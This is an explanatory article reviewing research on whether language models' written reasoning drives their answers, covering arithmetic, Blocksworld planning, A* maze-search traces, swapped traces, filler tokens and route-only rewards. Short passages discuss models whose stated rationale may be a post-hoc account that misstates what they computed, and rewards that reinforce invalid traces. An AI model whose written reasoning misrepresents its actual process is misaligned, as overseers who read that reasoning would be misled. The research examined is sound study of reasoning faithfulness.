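Stechly and colleagues used nested arithmetic to test whether slips in individual steps explain the models' failures. In a problem such as 6 / (7 − (5)), the model works from the innermost brackets outwards, first getting 2 and then 3. The team restricted every step's result to a single digit from 1 to 9, which left 118 possible single-step calculations. All five models tested got every one right. Yet when given worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo solved only 50.4% of problems with 1 to 29 steps.

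They concluded that accumulated error could not be the cause and that the model had failed to learn the algorithm. But at each step of a long problem, the model has to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression correctly, as well as do a sum, and the single-step test covered neither of these other tasks. A 5% failure rate per step would give an average of 51% over these lengths. The experiment does show that a model can know every operation and still be unable to carry out a long procedure.

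Another experiment used worked examples with deliberately incorrect reasoning. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had either flipped it or left it alone. In the other, it had to join the last letters of several words.

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 56.4% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% |
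| Correct worked examples | 98.9% | 51.1% |
| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8% | 48.2% |

The errors lowered scores by two or three points. On the last-letters task, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Stechly and colleagues cite similar 2023 results by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues.

It is tempting to conclude that models ignore the content of worked examples. But "let's think step by step" did about as well as the correct examples on both tasks, so GPT-4-Turbo apparently knew how to solve them already and needed only to write out the steps. With nothing new to learn from the examples, errors in them could do little harm. Blocksworld would be a much better place for this test, because there the instruction to think step by step barely helped while a correct procedure helped enormously. The paper reports no such test. (Training a model on irrelevant reasoning, as opposed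 to putting it in the prompt, is a separate experiment that researchers have run on maze solvers.)

Coin flips were also the only task where performance carried over well to longer problems. The examples involved at most three people, but accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 people. Stechly and colleagues pointed out that the task takes little more than counting. On the last-letter task, long answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The team interpreted this as imitation of the examples' style, though a model that loses its place in a correct procedure could make the same mistakes.

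### Reasoning models no longer need the demonstration

Reasoning models soon did well on the standard Blocksworld tests. PlanBench, a set of planning problems from 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld problems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 97.8% of them, while the best earlier language model had solved 62.6%. On Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same problems by renaming the actions and relations, o1 solved 52.8% and conventional models solved almost none.

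PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 45 new problems with up to 477 blocks, plus a version of them in which random strings replace all names. The prompt contained solved examples from two other kinds of planning problem but none from Blocksworld. The table shows how many of the 45 problems each system solved.

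| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 29 | 29 |

In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the towers from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had to demonstrate this general procedure to GPT-4, but Gemini used it without being shown. Gemini probably learned the procedure in training, since it also regularly recognised Blocksworld despite the random names.

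Renaming tests whether a model depends on familiar words, because it leaves the structure of the problem and every valid plan unchanged. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found that the share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as they renamed more of the relations. The changes for the Gemini models were small and inconsistent, which suggests that the strongest models depend much less on the words.

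Scores on Mystery Blocksworld still vary widely. Wizwand's *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld*, which collects published scores, lists 10.3% for DeepSeek V3 and 79.7% for R1, the reasoning model built on V3. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash but 33.3% for GPT-5.4. They used a language model to judge the answers, and GPT-5.4's score changed by up to six points when the judge graded the same answers again. That change is far too small to explain the gap between the two models, but differences in how long they reasoned might explain it.

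GPT-5.4 scored 100% when it translated the problems into a formal planning language, with software checking its translation, and a conventional planner found the plans. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 66.3% to 96.7% when it wrote a logic program instead of a plan. Both models evidently understood the disguised problems well enough to state them formally, and their main difficulty was finding the plan.

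### Does the reasoning describe how Gemini plans?

A plan's length can help show whether a model used the method it describes. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which most towers were irrelevant to the goal. In one problem, there are 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. Unstacking everything first would take 90 actions.

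In its reasoning on this problem, Gemini identifies the blocks above the two it needs and decides to clear only those. Its successful plans were often the shortest possible, which fits this account and rules out a strategy of unstacking every block. The list of blocks could still be a post-hoc rationalisation, and Google provides only summaries of the reasoning.

Bohnet and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, however large the problem. They infer that it simulates the plan one step at a time. But the summary also shows Gemini drafting the plan action by action before it answers. Any model that does this will write more for longer plans, whatever method it used to find them.

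Gemini's plans closely matched the optimum on only some of the problems, although the team describes them as doing so with "near-perfect precision". In a series that required increasing numbers of blocks from separate towers, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems, and only 21% with a shortest plan. When two of the required blocks shared each tower, it solved about as many, but only 10% with a shortest plan, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Gemini seems to do best when it can deal with each tower separately.

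### Evidence for two planning abilities

High Blocksworld scores may therefore be weak evidence of general planning ability, because a model with the right procedure hardly has to search. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues separated the parts of planning more directly. They used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions of eight types drawn from 13 kinds of planning problem. Some questions require the model to identify what changes after a given action, others the first step of a plan that fails, and others an action that can never become possible.

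The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. In the direct condition, the examples contained only answers and thinking mode was off. In the thinking condition, the examples included reasoning and thinking mode was on. Some models also worked as agents that could keep notes in files. On a set of 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with direct answers, 62.0% with thinking and 53.6% as an agent. Because the examples and the thinking mode changed together, the gain from the direct to the thinking condition can't be credited to either alone.

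To find out whether one ability explained the scores, Huang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. In the version that fitted best, a correct answer requires two abilities at once:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's first ability exceeds the question's difficulty by 2 and its second falls short by 2, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. Improving the first ability alone can't raise the chance above 12%.

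The researchers distinguish operational reasoning, which is working out whether an action is allowed and what it changes, from structural enumeration, which is working out what can or must happen across all the states a problem allows. Thinking raised the estimated operational ability by 1.81 and lowered the structural one by 0.39. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. On the question about impossible actions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 6.9% even with thinking.

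The evidence against a single ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly two. A model with four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better, and the researchers chose two partly for simplicity. The way the benchmark divides questions into types may also have shaped the result. Scores on the hardest structural questions were too close to zero to show small improvements, and the study left out the largest commercial models, which might behave differently.

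Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the Qwen models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, while the models' written verdicts were right 50% of the time. For questions about the effects of an action, the probe was right and the verdict wrong in 45% of cases. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled answers, so the models may not have been able to use all the information it found. Still, these results make it more plausible that a model could compute an obstacle's true position and misstate it in its rationale.

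In a final experiment, the researchers supplied the enumeration themselves. On questions about which facts can ever become true, a complete list of the reachable facts raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 55.4% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a partial list lowered the score to 36.9%. A list altered to support the wrong answer lowered the score by about 23 points. Incorrect examples had lowered GPT-4-Turbo's scores on coin-flip and last-letter problems by only two or three points, but those examples were about other problems, while the altered list contained false statements about the problem Qwen had to solve.

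## Correct maze routes after invalid search traces

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes and to write their reasoning as a log of search steps. A program can check each line of the log, so the researchers could count how often a correct plan followed reasoning that contained an error.

### How A* searches a small grid

The logs record the steps of A*, the search algorithm that also supplied the reference routes for PPNL. A* keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that it has found but not yet explored, and the closed list holds cells that it has explored. For each cell n it computes

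f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n on the best path found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the moves left to the goal. The usual estimate on a grid is the Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and ignores any walls.

At each step, A* takes the open cell with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal. Walls can only make a route longer, so the Manhattan distance never overestimates the remaining distance, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest route.

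This example extends the earlier grid, which is three cells wide and two high, with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0) and a wall between them at (1,0). It adds a third row on top in which only the left cell, (0,2), is free. The log below uses a format from *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). A "create" line adds a cell to the open list, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's x and y coordinates, then g and h, each prefixed with "c" to mark it as a cost.

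| Log line | f | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 0 c0 c2 | 2 | The start joins the open list |
| close 0 0 c0 c2 | 2 | A* explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c3 | 4 | Its only free neighbour joins the open list |
| close 0 1 c1 c3 | 4 | A* explores that neighbour |
| create 0 2 c2 c4 | 6 | The dead end joins the open list |
| create 1 1 c2 c2 | 4 | So does the cell above the wall |
| close 1 1 c2 c2 | 4 | A* picks this cell because its f is lower |
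| create 2 1 c3 c1 | 4 | The cell above the goal joins the open list |
| close 2 1 c3 c1 | 4 | A* explores it |
| create 2 0 c4 c0 | 4 | The goal joins the open list |
| close 2 0 c4 c0 | 4 | A* closes the goal and stops |

A* never explores the dead end, because the dead end's f value stays higher than that of every cell on the route. To recover the route, A* starts at the goal and goes from each cell back to the one that led to it. Reversing that path gives "up, right, right, down".

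### Replaying the log

Valmeekam and colleagues' checker reads the maze and the log and carries out the list operations itself. At each "create" line, it checks that the cell is free and next to the last closed cell. At each "close" line, it checks that the cell is on the open list and not already closed. At the end, it checks that the goal was closed in the log and that the model's route matches the log. The first version of the study also lists an error for closing a cell while another open cell has a lower f value.

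Any one of these errors makes the whole trace invalid. The team reports only the first error in each trace, because one wrong step can make many later lines wrong.

An invalid trace can still lead to the right route. Suppose a model writes the log above but adds one line after closing (1,1):

create 1 2 c3 c3

Cell (1,2) is a wall, so the step is illegal and the checker rejects the trace. But the extra line doesn't change the route, because the cell's f value is 6 and the search reaches the goal before it would explore that cell.

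Suppose instead that the extra line comes right after the start and reads "create 1 0 c1 c1". This line adds the wall cell between the start and the goal with an f of only 2, so a search that followed the rules would explore that cell next and go through the wall. If the model then wrote "up, right, right, down", its route would not follow from its search. The checker treats this trace and the harmless one the same way.

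### The models and their mazes

Lehnert and colleagues at Meta had already shown that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn to write such logs. On more than 90% of test mazes, their models wrote a log and route thousands of tokens long with no wrong tokens. Models that wrote a log first also found more routes than models trained on routes alone, especially with 100,000 or fewer training examples. The team did not examine how often a correct route came after a faulty log.

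Valmeekam's team took the design of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch, so the models had seen no English and no other puzzles. One model learned from 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm and another from 500,000 mazes in the style of Lehnert's study. Each maze measured 30 by 30 cells and came with its A* log and a shortest route. The team then tested both models on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types.

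| Maze type | How the program makes it | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Joins cells by random walks and erases any loops | No |
| Kruskal | Removes walls between unconnected regions | No |
| Depth-first search | Digs until it gets stuck, then backs up | No |
| Drunkard's walk | Digs caves by wandering at random through solid wall | Yes |
| Searchformer-style | Turns 30–50% of cells into walls at random and discards unsolvable grids | Yes |

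In a maze without loops, only one route joins any two cells without doubling back. A model therefore can't reach the goal by happening to take a different route, which GPT-4 may often have done on PPNL's small grids.

### Routes and traces on each type of maze

On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained model found a correct route 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those routes came after a valid trace. The first version of the study used a tenth as many training mazes and reported 50.1% and 95.2%, respectively. In that version, a model trained on routes without traces solved 4.0% of Wilson mazes, so writing the trace clearly helped.

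The model trained on Searchformer-style mazes produced more mismatches:

| Test mazes | Correct routes | Correct routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style (as in training) | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Depth-first search | 19.9% | 85.4% |

On the mazes most like the model's training data, almost one in five correct routes followed a search trace with an error. Loops probably explain part of this, since they let a faulty search end in a different but legal route. But loops can't explain all of it, because the share of valid traces was about the same in caves, which have loops, and in depth-first mazes, which don't.

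When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights, accuracy on Searchformer-style mazes was 64.9% instead of 56.2%, so differences of several points between models may mean little. The paper reports a trace validity of 58.9% for this second run. Validity is slightly lower than accuracy on every maze type, which suggests that it is a share of all mazes, not of correct routes. If so, about 91% of the correct routes had valid traces.

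Both measures also fell on longer problems. In a separate run on such problems, accuracy dropped to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of the correct routes had a valid trace.

### How strongly validity predicts a correct route

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that there is "a pronounced lack of correlation between solution correctness and trace validity". The share of correct routes with valid traces can't establish this, because that requires knowing how often valid and invalid traces each lead to a correct route. The group cites this work in *Position* (2025) as part of a wider argument against calling such text thoughts.

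The paper's percentages are detailed enough to estimate this. The figures below pool each model's 5,000 responses across the five maze types.

| Model | Correct routes after valid traces | Correct routes after invalid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson-trained | 2,087 of 2,130 (98%) | 84 of 2,870 (3%) |
| Searchformer-style-trained | 1,933 of 1,986 (97%) | 303 of 3,014 (10%) |

For the Wilson-trained model, a valid trace was more than 30 times as likely as an invalid one to lead to a correct route; for the other model, it was nearly ten times as likely. The correlation between validity and correctness, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, was about 0.95 for the Wilson-trained model and 0.86 for the other.

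The checker's definition of validity inflates these figures. A trace that follows the rules and closes the goal leads to a legal route, and the checker rejects the trace if the model writes a different route. So a trace that passes should nearly always come with a correct route, whatever kind of model wrote it.

One can correct for this by counting these mismatched traces as valid, since their logs broke no rule. There were about 412 of them for the Wilson-trained model and 336 for the other. Even if all of them came with wrong routes, valid traces would still lead to correct routes 82% and 83% of the time, and the correlations would still be strong, at 0.79 and 0.72.

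The link between valid traces and correct routes also holds within a single familiar maze type. Pooling maze types could mislead, because a model that fails on unfamiliar mazes will tend to get both the trace and the route wrong there. On the 1,000 Wilson mazes, at least 95% of the Wilson-trained model's valid traces, by the checker's own definition, led to correct routes, compared with 8–10% of its invalid ones. For the other model on Searchformer-style mazes, the figures are at least 90% and roughly 20%.

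The evidence supports the weaker claim that an invalid trace doesn't rule out a correct route. The mismatched traces also show that a model can complete a correct search and then write a route that doesn't match it. This may be a copying error. The log doesn't record which cell led to which, so the model has to trace the route back from the goal before writing it from the start.

A strong correlation doesn't prove that the model derives its route from the log either. Harder mazes could cause errors in both the log and the route, even if neither depended on the other. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on logs from unrelated mazes, which tests more directly whether the log has to be about the right maze.

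### One error in hundreds of lines

The checker's standard is strict for such long traces because rare errors add up, as they may have on tall block towers. A model that got one line in 1,000 wrong would produce an entirely valid 400-line trace only 67% of the time, which could explain part of the fall to 51.8%.

Some departures from A* may be improvements. Lehnert and colleagues took a model that imitated A* on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, and had it write many logs for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest log for each puzzle that still ended in an optimal plan and trained the model on those logs. After three rounds of this, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of test puzzles optimally with logs 26.8% shorter than A*'s. They say it no longer imitated A*. A checker that accepts only A* steps might therefore reject some of its logs even when the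 search was sound.

This table shows the first error in each response in the maze study, across all five maze types, and gives some idea of how serious the faults were.

| First error | Wilson-trained | Searchformer-style-trained |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can't parse a line | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Closes a cell that isn't on the open list | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Route doesn't match the log | 8.2% | 6.7% |
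| Explores a wall | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Other errors | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| No error | 42.6% | 39.7% |

Parsing errors are the most common, but they are hard to interpret because one could be a single garbled token in an otherwise good log or a log that never ends. Closing a cell that isn't on the open list is easier to interpret, since it means the search has jumped to a cell it had not yet found.

Only 3% and 10% of the invalid traces ended in correct routes, so the errors usually came with a real failure. Harmless slips, like the stray wall cell in the example, may still be common among the few hundred invalid traces that preceded correct routes. The published breakdown can't show whether they are, because it doesn't separate errors before correct routes from errors before wrong ones.

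The 18 or so correct routes that followed invalid traces on Wilson mazes are unlikely to be luck, because each maze has only one direct route. Either the errors were harmless or the model found the route without relying on the faulty part of the trace. The 4.0% success rate without traces suggests that a small model can occasionally find the route on its own.

Valmeekam and colleagues also ran their checker on Lehnert's original models, which have 15 to 175 million parameters. At every size, they found a significant number of correct routes after invalid traces. They noticed that under 1% of the logs in Lehnert's training data contained errors, and wrote their own version of A* to make sure their own training logs had none.

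### A pretrained model that could solve mazes without a log

The team then took Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes. The search steps were the same but written as English sentences, such as "Closing Node with coordinates (8,8)". Because the wording was fixed, a program could still check each step.

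| Test mazes | Trained on routes alone | Trained with correct logs | Correct routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Depth-first search | 78.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 33.7% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.2% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

On all three maze types without loops, every correct route came after a valid trace. Writing the trace also raised accuracy by 21 points on depth-first mazes, which is good evidence that the search steps were useful there. On Wilson mazes, the traces were valid but hardly necessary, since the model did almost as well without them. The researchers note that Qwen's earlier training may have included mazes.

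The mismatch was clearest in the study's caves, where two thirds of the correct routes followed invalid traces. The model also did better there when it wrote no trace. It could evidently find many cave routes by some other means, and it may have done so even when it wrote a trace first. Caves also have loops and open chambers, so a rough guess is more likely to work. Even before the extra training, Qwen solved 14.5% of them, compared with 1.3% of Wilson mazes.

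For these models, whether a search trace was valid depended heavily on how familiar the type of maze was. When the mazes resembled the training data, most correct routes followed a valid trace. On less familiar types, the models could still find some correct routes after an invalid trace.

### Trace length as a sign of effort

The maze logs allow a direct test of the common assumption that a reasoning model writes more when a problem needs more thought. The length of each A* log measures how many steps the search takes on that maze.

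Valmeekam and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between this length and the length of the model's own log. The correlation is 1 if ranking the mazes by either length gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the Wilson-trained model, it was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style ones.

The ordinary correlation on Wilson mazes, which depends on the lengths and not just their order, was only 0.40. A few logs that ran far too long could explain the difference. A Wilson maze of this size has 449 free cells, and each adds at most two lines of five tokens, so a valid log can't exceed about 4,500 tokens. The model could write up to 32,000 tokens, and across the tests it often reached that limit without finding a route.

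In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) suggest that the match between log length and search effort on Wilson mazes may come from the training data rather than from the model adapting to each problem. They describe it as "approximate recall". But the test mazes were new, so the model could not have memorized their logs. To write hundreds of correct lines, it had to work out from each maze which cells to explore, and its log grew longer when the search needed more steps. It had learned a search procedure that worked on one kind of maze, and log length tracked effort as long as the procedure worked.

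Palod and colleagues also gave a Wilson-trained model 100 grids with no interior walls. It solved only five, and on some of the easiest it wrote until it hit the 32,000-token limit. They take this as evidence that output length doesn't reflect difficulty, since crossing an empty grid should need almost no computation.

An empty grid is very unlike a Wilson maze, which never contains an open two-by-two block of cells. Although an empty grid is easy for a person, it can take A* many steps. With no walls, every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same f, so depending on how it breaks ties, A* may explore the whole rectangle before it closes the goal. Even so, a log that covered all 900 cells once would need only about 9,000 tokens, so the longest logs were far longer than the search required.

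Those logs were long because the search had gone wrong. Some traces in ordinary language may be long for the same reason, such as Claude Opus 4.6's failed responses on the largest text grids. But the maze models learned only to copy A*, while reasoning models learn from rewards on many kinds of problems, so the correlations found here may not apply to them.

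## Maze solvers trained on unrelated traces or rewarded only for the route

A valid log usually came with a correct route. To test whether the log has to be about the right maze, Valmeekam and colleagues kept every training maze and its correct route but paired them with the A* log of a different maze, which had its own walls, start and goal. A swapped log has the right format and records a real search, but it contains no information about the maze it accompanies. For the small grid with a wall at (1,0), a training example might contain a log that explores cells (17,4) and (17,5), followed by the correct route "up, right, right, down".

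### Routes alone, correct logs and swapped logs

The team trained models of the same design on 500,000 examples each. The table shows how often each model found a correct route on 1,000 new mazes of each type.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, routes only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson mazes, correct logs | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
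| Wilson mazes, swapped logs | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct logs | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped logs | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on unrelated traces never wrote a valid trace. On Wilson mazes, the model trained this way still scored 83.3%, against 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces. Two runs of the same training can differ by almost nine points, so the two effectively tied. Both scored far higher than the model trained on routes alone.

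Among models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, those with swapped logs solved clearly more mazes than those with correct logs. In caves generated by a drunkard's walk, which neither model had seen in training, the model with swapped logs solved 95.4% and the model with correct logs solved 62.1%. The gap was just as wide on the type of maze they had trained on, so it doesn't come only from better performance on unfamiliar layouts. It persisted when training started from different random weights (87.8% against 66.3% in caves), and a model trained on a different shuffle of the logs solved 92.5% of the caves.

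Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve performance without meaning anything for the problem at hand. That is right for these models, but a model trained on correct traces may find routes in a different way, so the result doesn't show that it ignores what it writes. When the Wilson-trained model with correct traces wrote an invalid one, it found a correct route only 3% of the time, which would be surprising if the trace made no difference.

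Broken logs may explain much of the swapped models' lead. The checker couldn't parse 31.1% of the logs from the Searchformer-trained model that learned from correct logs, but only 4.5% of those from the one that learned from swapped logs. A model that has learned to search must keep its log consistent with the maze for hundreds of lines, and on a hard maze the log may break down or run on to the token limit. A swapped log doesn't depend on the maze, so a hard maze can't cause these failures.

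A rough calculation supports this. If every correct route followed a log the checker could parse, then each Searchformer-trained model found a correct route after 65% of its parseable logs, pooled across the five maze types. The true figures are probably lower, since some correct routes probably followed unparseable logs, but unparseable logs could still account for the whole gap.

### Mixing correct and swapped logs

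The team also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes after swapping only some of the logs. Accuracy dropped when a small share of the logs were swapped, then recovered as the share approached 100%, eventually matching or exceeding the score with correct logs. With a quarter, half and three quarters of the logs swapped, the models solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of Wilson mazes.

Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning. *Position* more tentatively suggests that a consistent pattern may give the model something to fit.

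The dip also has a simpler explanation. The model can read the route off a correct log, but has to find it some other way when the log is swapped. A model trained on a mixture must learn both methods from fewer examples of each, and must work out which one applies. With three quarters of the logs swapped, only 12,500 examples show a correct search. One could test this explanation by labelling each training example as correct or swapped. If the dip disappeared, its cause would be confusion between the two methods, and the curve would be little evidence of whether meaning matters.

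### Why an irrelevant log might help

Learning to ignore a swapped log, which a model could plausibly do, would explain why the log does no harm but not why accuracy rises from 10% to 83%.

The log may help by giving the model more steps in which to process the maze internally, even if the words describe a different maze. If so, a row of dots as long as the log should work about as well, and cutting the log short at test time should lower accuracy.

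Another possibility is that the logs help during training. A swapped log still shows which cells are neighbours and how to count distances, and it provides far more text to learn from than the route does. The fixed format may also act as a regulariser, making the model less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. In that case, dots should do much worse than swapped logs, because they contain no information about grids.

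Valmeekam and colleagues suggest thinking of the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. They leave open why the addition helps.

### What meaningless filler can do

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) provide the clearest evidence that irrelevant tokens can support computation in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on a problem called 3SUM. The model receives a list of multi-digit entries and must determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits.

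On lists of twelve entries, the model scored 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. A model without dots scored 66%, near chance for this test, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

The dots helped only when the list was too long for the model to solve without them and the problem could be split into parts that the model could work on in parallel. In 3SUM, each dot position can add one pair of entries, and a later layer can check for a third entry that completes the sum.

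Training mattered just as much. Half the training examples contained written solutions that listed the pair sums, and the other half contained dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than with no dots. When the written solutions instead used steps that depended on earlier results, eight of nine models did not benefit from the dots.

Adding filler dots lets a transformer do more computation in parallel, but unlike written reasoning, it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on each other. Researchers therefore don't expect filler to let transformers decide in general whether two points in a graph are connected, a problem closely related to finding a route through a maze. This theoretical limit concerns problems that grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out success on mazes of 30 by 30 cells.

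The swapped maze models lacked the help that Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM model needed, because their training traces never included a correct search of the given maze, let alone one divided into parallel parts. If extra computation explains their success, they learned to use it much more easily than the 3SUM model did. This makes it more likely that they also learned something from the logs during training.

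By contrast, large pretrained models such as DeepSeek V3 can benefit from filler without special training. Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer immediately.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, as one would expect if the model uses those positions to work on the question. Scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0%, but several open-weight models did not improve. The team also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler, but neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning produced a lasting benefit. All these gains are much smaller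 than the gain from swapped logs on Wilson mazes.

### Swapped traces in school arithmetic

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on computer-generated word problems, where a program can check each step. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so every answer was a whole number from 0 to 22.

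| Operations in the problem | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 (as in training) | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Exactly 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% |

Short problems account for most of the 81.7%. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than any in training, it did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. Apparently, the model could do a few steps internally but needed relevant written steps for longer calculations.

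Giving harder problems longer traces didn't make up for the missing steps. Accuracy hardly changed (81.4%) when each problem's swapped trace had the same number of operations as its correct one.

The swapped maze models did comparatively well out of distribution, while the swapped arithmetic model failed. However, the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts but the same size, whereas the unfamiliar arithmetic problems required longer chains of steps.

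Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the tokens in 10% of the sentences in the training traces. The model trained on these traces never wrote one that passed the checker, yet it scored 60.1% on problems with 23 operations, about the same as the model trained on correct traces. When 30% of the sentences were scrambled, the score fell to 27.8%. A lightly scrambled trace still contains most of the intermediate results, so a trace can fail a strict checker and still be relevant.

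### Swapped logs and a pretrained model

The maze results changed when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B. For this model, swapped logs were no better than having no logs.

| Test mazes | Routes only | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Depth-first search | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

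The team describes these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because the version trained on swapped logs did far better than the original Qwen model. But training on routes alone produced the same improvement, so the gain came from practice on mazes and not from the irrelevant logs. Swapped logs gave the worst result of the three in caves, where they had helped the small models most.

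The small models show that irrelevant text before an answer can greatly improve it, but they are weaker evidence of how large models use their reasoning. Large models, unlike these, are pretrained on a huge amount of writing in which conclusions usually follow from what comes before, so they may be more likely to use the content of their own reasoning.

Pretrained models can also learn from flawed traces. *Position* describes experiments by Siddhant Bhambri and colleagues in which Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written reasoning with wrong final answers can work better than training on correct reasoning written by people. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the model would produce anyway. That can't explain the results for the small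 maze models, which weren't pretrained. A wrong final answer is also a milder fault than a swapped log, because the trace is still about the right problem and may contain many correct steps.

### Rewarding only the route

All these models learned by imitating examples. Reasoning models usually go through a further stage with outcome rewards, and Valmeekam and colleagues added one with a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It works as follows:

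1. The model writes a group of responses to the same maze, 16 in this study.
2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if the route is correct and 0 if it isn't. It ignores the log.
3. The software compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of its group by computing Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

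If 4 of the 16 routes are correct, each correct response gets A = (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The method applies the same value to every token in a response, including those in any false lines of its log.

The team used 10,000 new mazes of the type each model already knew. This table shows the results on that type.

| Model | Correct routes before and after | Correct routes with a valid trace, before and after |
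|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9%, 89.6% | About 98% throughout |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3%, 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct logs | 56.2%, 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
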